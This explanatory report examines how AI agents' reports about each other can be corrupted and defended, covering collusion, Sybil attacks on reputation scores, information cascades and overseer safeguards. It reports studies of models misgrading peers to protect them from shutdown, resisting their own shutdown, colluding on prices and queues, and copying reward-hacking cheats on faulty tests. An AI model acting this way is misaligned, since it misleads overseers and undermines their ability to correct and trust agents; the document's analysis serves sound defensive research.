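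It is often hard to tell which of these has happened. Under the criteria in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a contradiction alone isn't enough to label a model's answer deceptive. An overseer with many reports from A can check whether the false ones tend to favour A and its partners. Honest errors should hurt partners and rivals about equally, unless A reads its rivals' logs less carefully. But this check doesn't separate lies from inventions, because a model can invent details that suit its story, as MJ Rathbun seems to have done. To separate them, the overseer needs to know what A had read before it wrote the report. If A opened the right log and reported the opposite, it either misread the log or lied, but misreading is ruled out if A never opened the log.

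## What can several agents do by reporting together?

Several agents that coordinate their reports can make a cheat look reliable or an honest agent look like a cheat. This defeats the obvious defence against a single liar, which is to ask another agent. The agents don't need an agreement, because those with the same bias can produce matching reports without communicating.

Suppose that agent B fakes tests and wants agent C to hire it anyway. B and agent D can agree to recommend each other after every job, whatever the quality of the work. B can get D and others to accuse an honest competitor. It can agree with its past partners that none of them will mention the others' misconduct. Or B's owner can register twenty more agents and have them all recommend B.

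An agreement to stay silent is harder to maintain with more witnesses. If ten agents saw B fake its tests, and each independently keeps quiet 90% of the time, all ten keep quiet only about 35% of the time. Mutual praise and joint accusation can still work if one agent defects, because nine false reports are nearly as persuasive as ten. A single owner who runs twenty accounts faces no risk of defection.

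### What false reports do to a score

Many reputation systems turn reports into a number. A common choice is the beta reputation score:

score = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2),

where "good" and "bad" are the numbers of good and bad reports about an agent. An agent without any reports scores 0.50. The score estimates the chance that the agent's next job will go well, for someone who started out thinking that every success rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely. (The name comes from the beta distribution, which describes that person's beliefs.) The estimate makes sense only if the reports are true and each one describes a different job.

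B has two good reports and six bad ones, so it scores 3/10. The table shows how that could change.

| What happens | Good reports | Bad reports | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reports honestly | 2 | 6 | 0.30 |
| Partners add 4 false praises | 6 | 6 | 0.50 |
| Partners add 20 false praises | 22 | 6 | 0.77 |
| The six dissatisfied partners keep quiet | 2 | 0 | 0.75 |
| B's owner registers it again under a new name | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

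Silence from B's partners raises its score almost as much as twenty false praises would, and gives an overseer no false statement to disprove. Even if one of the six partners does report, B scores 0.60, twice what it would score with honest reports. The last row shows that any agent scoring below 0.50 gains by discarding its name.

Twenty false praises may still not win B the job. An honest competitor, agent E, with eight good reports and no bad ones, scores 0.90, and B would need 60 false praises to match that. It takes much less effort to add three false accusations against E, which lower E's score to 0.69, below the 0.77 that B gets from twenty praises. Three accusations do even more damage to an agent without a record, lowering its score from 0.50 to 0.20.

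The formula fails here because it counts every report as new evidence. If C knew that the twenty praises had a single source and counted them as one report, B's score would rise only to 0.36. Counting each reporter once would stop D from raising B's score further by repeating its praise, but it wouldn't stop B's owner from using twenty accounts.

### Giving trusted reporters more weight

EigenTrust, an algorithm that researchers at Stanford published in 2003 for file-sharing networks, gives a report more weight if the reporter has a good reputation. This sounds circular, because the reporter's reputation depends on other reports, whose weight depends on other reputations. EigenTrust gets around the problem by repeating a simple calculation:

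1. Each agent subtracts its bad experiences with each partner from its good ones, and counts a negative result as zero.
2. It divides its trust among its partners in proportion to these results, so that the shares add up to 100%.
3. The system gives all the initial trust to a few agents that its operator has reason to rely on.
4. Every agent passes its trust on according to its shares, except for a fixed fraction (say 10%) that goes back to the agents trusted at the start. The system repeats this step until the scores stop changing.

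An agent's final score is therefore

score = 0.9 × (trust that other agents pass to it) + 0.1 × (its share of the initial trust).

An account has a score of zero unless an agent with some trust passes trust to it, and praise from such an account has no effect. Twenty fake accounts would therefore not help B unless B, or another agent with some trust, gave them trust. Joint accusations also lose most of their effect, because a negative report can remove only the trust that the accuser had placed in the target. For the same reason, a true warning about B has no effect if it comes from an agent that never trusted B.

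Colluders can still gain if honest agents trust at least one of them. Suppose a network contains 18 honest agents and two others, B and D. B has done enough good work to receive 5% of the honest agents' trust, roughly an equal share, and D receives none. If B gives its trust to honest agents, it ends up with 4.3% of all the trust in the network and D gets nothing. If B and D instead give all their trust to each other, B ends up with 16% and D with 15%, while the average honest agent has 3.8%.

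This happens because trust flows in from the honest agents and then passes back and forth between B and D. Only the 10% that returns to the initially trusted agents leaves the pair. D gets almost four times the score of an average honest agent, though it has satisfied no honest agent. D could be a second account belonging to B's owner. Further accounts wouldn't raise B's score, since D already passes back as much trust as the system allows.

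### What fake identities can do to any symmetric score

Computer scientists call the use of many fake identities a Sybil attack. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric reputation function can withstand it, except trivial ones such as giving everybody the same score. A reputation function is symmetric if it calculates scores only from the pattern of reports and ignores which agent is which, so two agents that swapped names and all their reports would also swap scores. The beta score is symmetric, and so is EigenTrust if every agent gets an equal share of the initial trust.

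In the proof, B's owner registers one fake account for every agent in the network and has the fake accounts copy the real agents' reports about each other. The network now has two identical halves, so a symmetric function gives the best agent in the real half and its copy the same score. B's owner therefore controls an account that nobody outranks, without having done any work.

The result shows that such an attack is always possible, but the owner may need as many accounts as there are agents. The attack is probably easier among AI agents than among people, since an owner can run many copies of one program and have them write varied, plausible reports. A much smaller attack is enough against the beta score.

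Traupman, a computer scientist at Berkeley, discusses making new accounts costly, and argues that if this doesn't stop fake users, the best defence is to detect them and discount what they report. With AI agents, it isn't always clear what should count as fake. An owner may run twenty agents that all do real work for different clients. If the owner tells all of them to recommend B, C should still treat them as one witness.

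Asymmetric functions can do better because they treat some agents as a starting point for trust. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, credit Cheng and Friedman with showing that some of these functions resist fake identities. One approach, which Traupman mentions, uses maximum flow. C treats trust like water in a network of pipes, and B's score is the largest amount that can flow from C to B. If the pipes from honest agents to the owner's accounts can carry 5 units in total, none of those accounts can receive more than 5, however many accounts the owner has.

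Under this approach, different agents see different scores for B, and an honest newcomer with no connection to C gets a score of zero. Asymmetry alone is also not enough to prevent collusion. EigenTrust is asymmetric when only a few agents receive the initial trust, yet B and D still gained by trusting only each other.

### Two colluders among language models

A language model might detect that a report is implausible, which a formula can't do. Zhu and colleagues tested this in ALIGN by adding two attackers that always refused to help, falsely praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most of the models they tested, the regular agents earned more on average than the attackers. They explain that capable agents compared the public reports, discounted the invented criticism and helped the attackers less as their refusals accumulated. Zhu's slides about the work leave out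 the word "most", but with the other models the attackers did at least as well as the agents they were exploiting.

A helper loses 1 and the recipient gains 5, but the attackers never help, so they never take that loss. A regular agent that always helps therefore earns more than the attackers only if it receives help over 20 percentage points more often than they do. The attackers must have missed out on a lot of help.

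But the comparison can't show how much the false criticism hurt its targets. If regular agents received help 60% of the time and attackers 20% of the time, the regular agents would earn more, even if they could have received help every time without the false criticism. Measuring the damage would require comparing the regular agents' earnings with what they earn when nobody lies about them.

The attackers were also easy to recognise because they refused every time, so every agent that depended on them became a witness against them. Competent colluders would do good work for most partners, as B did in the EigenTrust example, and lie only about a competitor whose job they wanted. They might also outnumber the honest witnesses. ALIGN's test included neither case, so its result is encouraging mainly as evidence about defending against crude collusion.

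### Matching reports without an agreement

Agents can also help a target by all overrating it. The peer-preservation study found that models protect one another. In some of its tasks, a model had to grade another agent that would be shut down if graded accurately, and models gave higher grades than the work deserved.

*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a replication by a different group, describes these tasks in detail. In one, the model summarises a year of financial data for the other agent and assigns a grade from A to C. The data show steady losses, so the company's guidelines require a C, which triggers the shutdown. In another, the model scores 20 of the other agent's answers, which the experimenters designed to fall below the pass mark.

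The model also learns how well it and the other agent have worked together, from a company file, its instructions or a stored memory. This record gives the other agent a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

The replication covered five of the original eight models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, task and shared history. The models favoured their peers whatever the history, and more so if it was good. For GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the rates of protective behaviour were within 10 percentage points of the original rates, but for Gemini 3 Flash they differed by more than 20. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size. The "up to 99%" figure in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* doesn't establish the size either, because it covers everything the models did to protect a peer, not only misgrading.

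Even a moderate leaning can change a reputation considerably. Suppose half of B's six dissatisfied partners file a good report instead of a bad one because they expect a bad one to get B shut down. B's score doubles from 0.30 to 0.60. The three partners never contacted each other, so an overseer looking for a conspiracy wouldn't find one.

The replication tested whether AI models were siding with other AI models by replacing the agent with a human employee who would be fired after a low score. Across the four models tested this way, protection of humans and of AI agents didn't differ significantly. An overseer who asks agents to assess people should therefore expect similar leniency if a low score could get someone fired.

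Duke University's *I'm Sorry HAL, I Can't Say That* (2026) gives two possible causes. Models may have absorbed human loyalty from their training data, which would explain why they are more lenient towards cooperative peers. Or they may have learned to avoid causing harm and now apply this too broadly, to the deletion of a useful program, which would explain why they are lenient even towards uncooperative peers. The replication measured only how often the behaviour occurred, so it can't confirm either.

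The presence of a peer can also change how a model acts when its own shutdown is at stake. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, four models faced shutdown decisions while evaluating themselves, with or without information about a peer, or while evaluating a peer. Information about a peer raised the rate at which GPT-4o acted to preserve itself from 1% to 43%, and Gemini 3 Flash's rate from 2% to 83%. The paper sorts the four models into three profiles: strategically overriding the decision, refusing on normative grounds, and complying fully. For some models, then, an overseer who tests an agent alone may learn little about how honestly it will assess itself in a team.

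### Does the staged scenario explain the misgrading?

These scenarios are artificial. The documents describe the relationship, the pass mark and the coming shutdown, and a model trained on many stories about loyal machines may be acting out the story it was expected to follow. According to Fortune, research by Google DeepMind suggested that prompt wording largely explained earlier findings about models resisting their own shutdown. The peer-preservation results are also unstable. When the original researchers reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up, their results differed from those they had published.

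Still, staging doesn't easily explain the whole pattern. Dawn Song, who led the original study, told Fortune that the prompt didn't mention protecting peers. Models were also more lenient when the shared history was better, even though the threat of shutdown was the same for every history. A sceptic can answer that the history is a cue, because a model can infer from a trust score of 9.5 that it is in a story about friendship.

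That answer has some force, but it shouldn't reassure an overseer much. Agents at work will also have records of their dealings with the agents they assess, and may know what happens to an agent with bad grades. If those details can bias a grade, it hardly matters whether the model is acting out a story. Most likely, the leaning is real but its strength depends heavily on wording, so the rates can't be assumed to hold in a workplace.

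### Would an overseer notice collusion?

Agents can also start to collude because it benefits them, without being told to or explicitly agreeing to. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran groups of agents through 15 scenarios. In one, agents acting as sellers gradually began keeping prices high, although they had no explicit channel for coordinating. In another, agents competed for a limited supply of cheap computing time and could pay a fee to guarantee their place in the queue. Pairs of agents began to fast-track each other while the rest waited.

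Huang and colleagues report that such group behaviour arose frequently across repeated trials. They also found that agents told to behave fairly or not to collude often continued anyway if collusion was still profitable and nothing in the environment enforced the rule. An instruction to report honestly might fail in the same way if agents earn more by praising each other.

These agents competed over prices and queues rather than reputations, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about gossip. But mutual fast-tracking works much like mutual praise, because each agent benefits from favouring the other at the expense of everyone outside the pair. In another scenario, which is closer to gossip, an agent that knew something its colleagues didn't could leave out, distort or invent details in its report to increase its own payoff. The recipients then acted on the report, and the teamwork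 looked successful from the outside.

An overseer who relies on agents' messages may miss collusion, or accuse agents that discussed it but didn't carry it out. *Colosseum* (2026) describes an audit of agents that were supposed to cooperate as a group but could form a coalition within it. A coalition of GPT-4.1-Mini agents increased its advantage by 18.5% over the baseline, even though an AI judge found very little collusive behaviour. Agents running Kimi K2 models often discussed collusion but didn't carry it out.

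For gossip, a better test compares how members of a suspected group rate each other with how outsiders rate them after seeing the same work. This could expose B and D, because no honest partner would share their praise for each other. The test is much less useful when the outsiders share the group's bias. The five models in the peer-preservation replication came from five different companies and all favoured their peers, so an overseer who picked outside graders from among them could get the same inflated grade from every one.

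## How does one report become everyone's belief?

Honest agents can all come to believe the same false report, even if none of them has a reason to help or harm the target. This happens when later agents follow earlier verdicts instead of their own evidence, or when they count one report several times because it reached them by several routes. Copies of one model can also make the same mistake without hearing from each other. Language models follow earlier choices more than people do in some experiments and less in others. They can pick up both opinions and misconduct from each other.

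### How a cascade starts

The economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* how sensible people can end up ignoring what they know. Their model describes people deciding one after another whether to adopt something, such as a new kind of seed, but it applies equally to agents judging a target.

Suppose there is initially a 50% chance that agent B faked its tests. A long line of agents check B privately, and each check is right 70% of the time. The agents then announce their verdicts one by one. Each agent hears all the earlier verdicts but doesn't see the evidence behind them. Each wants to be right and flips a coin if guilt and innocence seem equally likely.

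If B is innocent, a false accusation can take over like this:

1. The first agent has only its own check to go on, so it announces the result. It accuses B 30% of the time.
2. The second agent can tell from this accusation what the first one found. If its own check also points to guilt, it accuses B. If its check clears B, the two results cancel out and it flips a coin.
3. If both have accused B, the third agent accuses B too, whatever its own check showed. Two accusations make guilt about three times as likely as innocence, and a check that clears B only brings the probability of guilt down to 57%.
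4. The fourth agent knows that the third would have accused B in any case, so it learns nothing from the third verdict. It faces the same choice as the third agent and decides the same way, and so does everyone after it.

In an information cascade, each agent copies earlier decisions and ignores its own evidence. The cascade starts with the third agent if the first two agree. If they disagree, their evidence cancels out and the third agent is in the same position as the first.

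After two verdicts, there is a 59.5% chance that the group has settled on the right answer, a 19.5% chance that it has settled on the wrong one, and a 21% chance that it hasn't settled. An unsettled group faces the same odds again with the next two agents. The chance of ending up wrong is therefore 0.195/0.79, or about 25%. If each check is right with probability *p*, the general formula is

chance of a wrong cascade = (1 − *p*)(2 − *p*) / [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)].

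A single agent would be wrong 30% of the time, and a line of a thousand agents does only slightly better. If eleven agents reported their own results without hearing each other, and an overseer went with the majority, the overseer would be wrong only about 8% of the time. If each agent's check were right 90% of the time instead of 70%, the line would still be wrong 6% of the time, but a majority of eleven would be wrong about 0.03% of the time.

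An overseer can also read far too much into agreement. If the first eleven verdicts are all accusations, the probability that B is guilty is only about 75%, the same as after the first two. If eleven agents had all accused B without hearing one another's verdicts, the odds of guilt would be more than 11,000 to 1.

Each of these agents makes the best guess it can, but when one copies the agents before it, its own evidence doesn't reach the agents that come later.

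### What starts and stops a cascade

A cascade can start even sooner if the first agent is slightly better informed than the others and they know it. If the first agent is right 71% of the time and the rest 70%, the second agent always defers to the first, and so does everyone else, so the group is wrong 29% of the time. As Bikhchandani and colleagues point out, everyone after the second agent would be better off if the first were slightly less accurate than the others, because the second would then use its own evidence. Letting the most trusted agent speak first can therefore be a mistake.

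Cascades are also easy to break because they contain so little evidence. A public finding slightly less reliable than one agent's check is enough to make the next agent consider its own evidence again, however many agents have already copied the verdict. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that, if each check is right 75% of the time, the thousandth agent is in a correct cascade 81% of the time without public findings, 86% with an average of one public finding per thousand agents, and 98% with ten. An overseer could therefore undo many copied accusations by inspecting B a few times and publishing the results.

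Agents can also avoid getting stuck on a mistake by passing on their evidence instead of their verdicts. If every agent posted what its own check showed, results in B's favour would accumulate until the group changed its mind. An overseer could get a similar benefit by collecting reports before the agents share them with each other.

The model assumes that every agent has its own evidence about B. This is too optimistic if agents that believe the accusation avoid B, because an overseer who broke the cascade would then find that they had little private evidence.

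Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the theory with people. The experimenters chose one of two urns without revealing which. Participants took turns publicly predicting which urn it was, each having privately seen a draw from it and heard the earlier predictions. They earned money for correct predictions. When the early predictions leaned one way, cascades formed in most rounds.

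Hung and Plott (2001) repeated the experiment in *Information Cascades* and added a version that rewarded people for conforming to others. They were thinking of proceedings where witnesses have an incentive to give matching reports. They again observed substantial cascades. An overseer who rewards witnesses for agreeing with each other would create the same incentive.

### When agents average each other's opinions

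The agents in the cascade model work out what earlier agents must have seen. Agents in Morris DeGroot's model follow a simpler rule. In each round, every agent replaces its opinion with an average of the opinions it hears, often including its own. Wu's learning agents combined their ratings of each other in this way.

Suppose agents A, C and D each have an opinion of B, from 0 (certain that B faked its tests) to 1 (certain that it didn't). A and C talk with D but not with each other. D has misread a log and starts at 0, while A and C start at 1. Each agent gives equal weight to its own opinion and to every opinion it hears.

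| Round | A | D | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The agents settle at 4/7, or about 0.57, although the plain average of their starting opinions is 0.67. If A had misread the log instead of D, they would have settled at 5/7, or about 0.71. D's mistake affects the final opinion more because D has more connections.

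*Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2007) shows that when attention is mutual and agents weight everyone they hear equally, an agent's influence on the final opinion is proportional to the number of agents it listens to, including itself. A and C each listen to two agents and D listens to three, so A and C each have 2/7 of the influence and D has 3/7.

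D gets the extra weight because its first opinion comes back to it. In round 1, D's starting opinion makes up a third of its new one. A and C mix that starting opinion into theirs in the same round, so in round 2 D hears it again from both. It now makes up 4/9 of D's opinion, though D has looked at nothing new. *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003) calls this failure to allow for repetition "persuasion bias". Similarly, suppose D has no evidence and simply forwards A's accusation to C. If C also hears it from A and averages the two reports with its own opinion, it counts A's evidence twice.

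Adding witnesses doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If 999 agents each talk only with the same central agent, that agent's first opinion still gets a third of the total weight. Golub and Jackson prove that a growing group whose members start with independent errors converges on the truth only if the weight of its most influential member shrinks towards zero. A coordinating agent that every message passes through would keep far too much influence, even if it never lied.

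In most gossip, only a few agents start with an opinion. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents*, by Banerjee, Breza and colleagues, extends the averaging model to this case. In their model, an agent's influence is roughly proportional to how many uninformed agents first hear of the event through it. A careless witness that posts immediately can therefore have more influence than a careful one that checks the logs first.

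In a cascade, most of the group's evidence never enters the discussion, while averaging includes all of it but weights it wrongly. Agents could avoid the weighting problem by recording where each report came from, so that a receiver can recognise a repeat.

### How readily do language models follow each other?

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, adapted the Music Lab, a well-known experiment with people, for AI agents. They ran it with 13 models, using only one model in each population of agents. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each model, one population worked without seeing other agents' choices, which showed how appealing each song was to that model. In 16 other populations of 720 agents each, every agent saw how many recommendations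 each song already had, and eight of these populations also saw the songs in order of popularity.

Every model's recommendations moved away from its independent judgement when agents could see the counts. On average, this shift was about nine times as large as among people when agents saw only the counts, and four times as large when they also saw the songs in order. The first 30 agents had a lasting effect. For all 13 models, their choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal did when the lists were ordered.

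People in the original experiment tended to correct early mistakes. In 15 of 16 groups, later choices matched the songs' appeal better than earlier ones did. The models showed no consistent tendency to correct themselves.

Models that reason before answering herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when the songs were in order. The comparison with people is rough, since people listened to music and the models read lyrics. The experiment also had no right answers, so the agents faced no penalty for following the crowd.

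Models seem to resist their peers' wrong answers better when they can work out the answer themselves. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) asked 12 open-weight models questions of fact, perception and logic, and showed them seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer. The models switched to the peers' answer 13% of the time, compared with about 32% for people in the older experiment on which the study was based. Asking the models to reason first lowered their rate to 7%.

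These results are consistent with each other if agents follow others mainly when they have little evidence of their own. A model can check the answer to a logic puzzle, but it has no independent way to know whether people will like a song. Agent C has never worked with B, so its situation is probably closer to judging the song.

A larger majority can also increase conformity. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), one measure of conformity for Llama 3 70B rose from 33% when three peers agreed to 70% when six did. The paper also reports that a single dissenter made another model, Qwen2-72B, conform more on a different measure. In classic experiments with people, by contrast, one dissenter who gave the right answer cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%.

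Soffer and colleagues found that the effect of a dissenter depends on group labels. They told each model that it and its peers belonged to certain groups, such as AI or human, one model family or another, or "blue" or "green". Models followed a wrong majority 17% of the time when it came from their own group and 8% of the time when it came from another. Adding a correct dissenter from the majority's group made almost no difference. But when the wrong majority came from the model's own group and the dissenter came from another, the model followed the majority more often, 21% of the time.

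So if several agents from one model family falsely accuse B, an honest witness from another family might strengthen the accusation. Most of these label effects disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, so the danger is greatest in systems that ask agents for quick verdicts.

*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito et al., 2026) distinguishes between agents that conform because others may know better and agents that conform to avoid conflict or gain acceptance. The cascade model covers only the first reason. An agent that conforms for the second reason might give a different answer in private, so an overseer could learn something by asking it separately.

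It is unclear whether better models are safer. Hashemi and colleagues found less herding among more capable models, but *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports more. In its tests, agents judged applications one after another after seeing the earlier judgements. Models with at least 70 billion parameters agreed over 99.9% of the time and corrected less than 0.1% of errors. The paper attributes this to cascades, and argues that capable models write convincing explanations that make dissent harder. But the large models might have made the same judgements alone, so the agreement rate by itself is weak evidence of copying.

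When an agent described a risk as "slightly elevated but acceptable", later agents tended to treat it as a warning. They turned down 23% more applications than when they saw the same data in neutral words. In the same way, without anyone lying, a mild doubt about B could become an accusation.

### Agreeing without talking

Copies of one model tend to misread a log in the same way because they have the same training and weights. Randomness in how they produce answers sometimes makes them differ, but it doesn't remove a bias they all share.

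Different models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often pairs of models give the same answer when both are wrong. On questions with three wrong options, two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. Two related Llama models agreed 97% of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and also between more accurate models. So an overseer who replaces less accurate witnesses with more accurate ones may get fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes may overlap more.

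This overlap makes voting much less useful. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* provides a way to estimate how many witnesses several models are really worth. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, where 0 would mean that they were unrelated and 1 that they always moved together. The usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. If all the models are equally accurate, averaging *n* forecasts with correlation *r* is worth as much as averaging

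*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

independent ones. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are therefore worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and adding more models like them could never raise this above 1.3. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1. These are older models, and forecasting is not the same as judging an agent's work, but the calculation shows how little a second opinion can add. Copies of a single model would probably add even less. The earlier example of two flags shows the same problem from the overseer's side.

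To test whether agents agree because of gossip, an overseer can borrow the design of the song experiment and give the same log to fresh copies that haven't heard anything about B. If the copies clear B, the other agents were probably following each other. If the copies accuse B too, gossip isn't needed to explain the agreement, but the accusation could still be wrong, and the overseer needs different evidence to settle that, such as running B's code again.

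### Can a report teach the misconduct it describes?

Conduct can spread between agents much as opinions do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, with the designs and predictions fixed in advance. The agents wrote code for problems with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade them to tailor their code to the tests. In most experiments, agents could see a record of their teammates' code, often labeled "accepted" or "rejected".

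When agents worked alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat. Labelling a cheat "rejected" reduced copying, but most agents still copied it. In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. One likely reason is that a rejected cheat still gives agents working code that passes the faulty test.

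Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours without labels. One agent in each network always cheated. When the honest agents Vaid had planted stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Cheating passed from neighbour to neighbour, since 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share after three rounds was 12%.

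Warnings worked best before the system had approved the cheat. In smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record labeled it as accepted. A second warning also helped. In teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But an honest agent's note about the problem had almost no effect when Vaid put it in the record of code instead of the team chat.

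About 80% of Vaid's agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test. The effect varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

Ozer and colleagues found much weaker peer influence in their similar experiment. When agents had no notice of monitoring, 70% cheated after the scripted teammate announced that it had cheated, compared with 64% when the teammate stayed silent. With notice of monitoring, the rates were 62% and 61%. They also found no clear evidence that the other three agents spread cheating among themselves, but so few of them posted anything that the experiment could hardly have detected it.

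The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Most of the agents in Ozer and colleagues' experiment cheated even when their teammate was silent, so there was less room for an increase, and some agents never opened their teammate's message. The teammate also described its trick in words, while Vaid's agents saw working code. If this difference matters, a detailed report of misconduct is riskier than a vague one.

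Explanations that excuse misconduct may help it spread. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) tested chains in which each agent saw code only from the agent before it. On hard tasks, cheating persisted along several chains after the original cheater had gone. It increased along chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents when the code included comments justifying the cheat. On the full set of tasks, including easier ones, honest code that passed generally diluted the cheating.

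If A reports B by posting B's cheat to a shared channel, A could therefore lead more agents to cheat, even if everyone agrees that B did wrong. Vaid's warnings avoided much of this risk because they named the faulty test and the rule against exploiting it. Vaid didn't test a warning that also included a working cheat. Until someone does, it is safer for A to send the full code to the overseer and tell its peers only which test is faulty and that they must not exploit it.

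Vaid also proposes testing whether removing rejected cheats from the shared record would stop the spread. An overseer who tried this would have to keep a private copy of the deleted code, because it may be the only proof that A's report was true.

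## Which designs make reports harder to abuse?

An overseer can reduce the benefit of lying by collecting reports separately, requiring evidence and checking some reports at random. Methods that only compare reports with each other tend to fail once liars make up about half of the witnesses. Most safeguards also discourage some honest witnesses or shut out honest newcomers, so adding more safeguards doesn't always help.

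| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attach evidence and record who saw it | Invented claims and repeated hearsay | Exposes private work | A live registry where evidence is optional |
| Collect reports before showing any | Cascades and retaliation | Fewer and later reports | Field and laboratory data on people |
| Use witnesses built on different models | Shared mistakes | Extra computing, more disagreement | Mostly indirect |
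| Pay for informative reports | Careless or dishonest reporting | Can reward joint silence | Theory, tests on exam questions |
| Audit at random | Lies that no other witness exposes | Inspections | Theory, use in a university course |
| Charge for identities or verify them | Fake accounts | Keeps out honest newcomers | Data on fake reviewers |
| Give accurate witnesses more weight | Unreliable witnesses | Many checked reports | Mostly theory |
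| Let reports expire and targets appeal | False accusations that stick | Cheats recover too | Simulation, field data |

### Evidence, and a record of who saw it

When agent A reports that agent B faked its tests, A should attach the log it read, and the platform should record whether A opened it. The overseer can then discount A's claim if A never opened the log, and can count ten reports as one if they all repeat A's. The platform has to keep this record itself because agents can forge their own records, as some agents in the Hugging Face attack learned to do.

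Agent A can still mislead by attaching a genuine log and leaving out another that explains it, so agent B needs a chance to add what is missing. Attachments can also expose confidential code. An overseer can limit that exposure by keeping the evidence private and telling agent C only the result, but C then has to trust the overseer.

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering and rating AI agents on blockchains, which are public databases that no single organisation controls. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected more than 150,000 ratings from three blockchains up to mid-May 2026. Reviewers could attach proof that they had paid for a job, but few ratings referred to a transaction that anyone could verify. The scores weren't comparable either, since one reviewer might rate an agent's uptime and another its success rate. Xiong and colleagues conclude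 that the ratings, in their current form, can't be used as a sign of trustworthiness.

### How Cairn combines ratings

*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a reputation service for AI agents. An agent looks up a data source, a tool or another agent before using it, and rates it afterwards from 0 (harmful) to 1 (flawless). The agent also gives its rating a weight, which should be 1 for direct use and 0.5 for inspection only. It can add an explanation and measurements for other agents to read.

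Cairn uses a version of the beta score in which every rating loses half its weight every three days. It also pulls the score towards 0.5 when there is little evidence:

score = *cm* + (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* = *n*/(*n* + 3).

Here *m* is the beta score and *n* is the total remaining weight of the ratings. Cairn reports *c* as its confidence, so C can tell an agent without ratings (*c* = 0) from one with a mixed record. One rating of 0 lowers a new agent's score only from 0.50 to 0.46, but ten of them lower it to 0.18. If nobody rates the agent again, its score returns to 0.44 after nine days.

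Chard and colleagues tested the scoring with simulated agents, averaging over 100 runs.

| Agents | Their work | Their ratings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Persistent liars" | Always wrong | Truthful | Nearly all caught, unless others refuse to use low-scoring agents |
| Slanderers | Always wrong | 0 for everyone | Almost no honest agents wrongly flagged while slanderers are a minority, nearly all flagged as they approach half |
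| Colluders | Correct only for each other | 1 for each other, 0 for outsiders | Caught while they are a minority, after which detection collapses |
| Camouflaged agents | Correct at first, then always wrong | Truthful | 95% caught by the end of the simulation, the rest in a longer run |

The "liars" lie in their work but not in their ratings, so catching them shows that Cairn can identify bad workers when witnesses are honest. The slanderers and colluders are the ones that test whether Cairn can withstand false gossip, and it does so only while honest raters outnumber them.

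How agents choose their partners strongly affects how well the system detects bad agents. Chard and colleagues measured detection of the "liars" with the F1 score, which is 1 if the system flags every bad agent and no good ones. F1 was 1.00 when agents chose partners at random and 0.94 when they favoured partners with higher scores. It fell to 0.07 when they refused partners scoring below 0.5, because nobody collected new evidence about the suspects and the old evidence faded. An overseer could avoid this by giving suspected agents small jobs under supervision.

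The camouflaged agents went through a similar cycle. After they were exposed, other agents mostly avoided them. Then their bad ratings faded, and they disappointed new clients before Cairn flagged them again. They never lied in the ratings they gave, so the simulation doesn't show what happens when a witness earns trust with accurate reports and then makes a false accusation.

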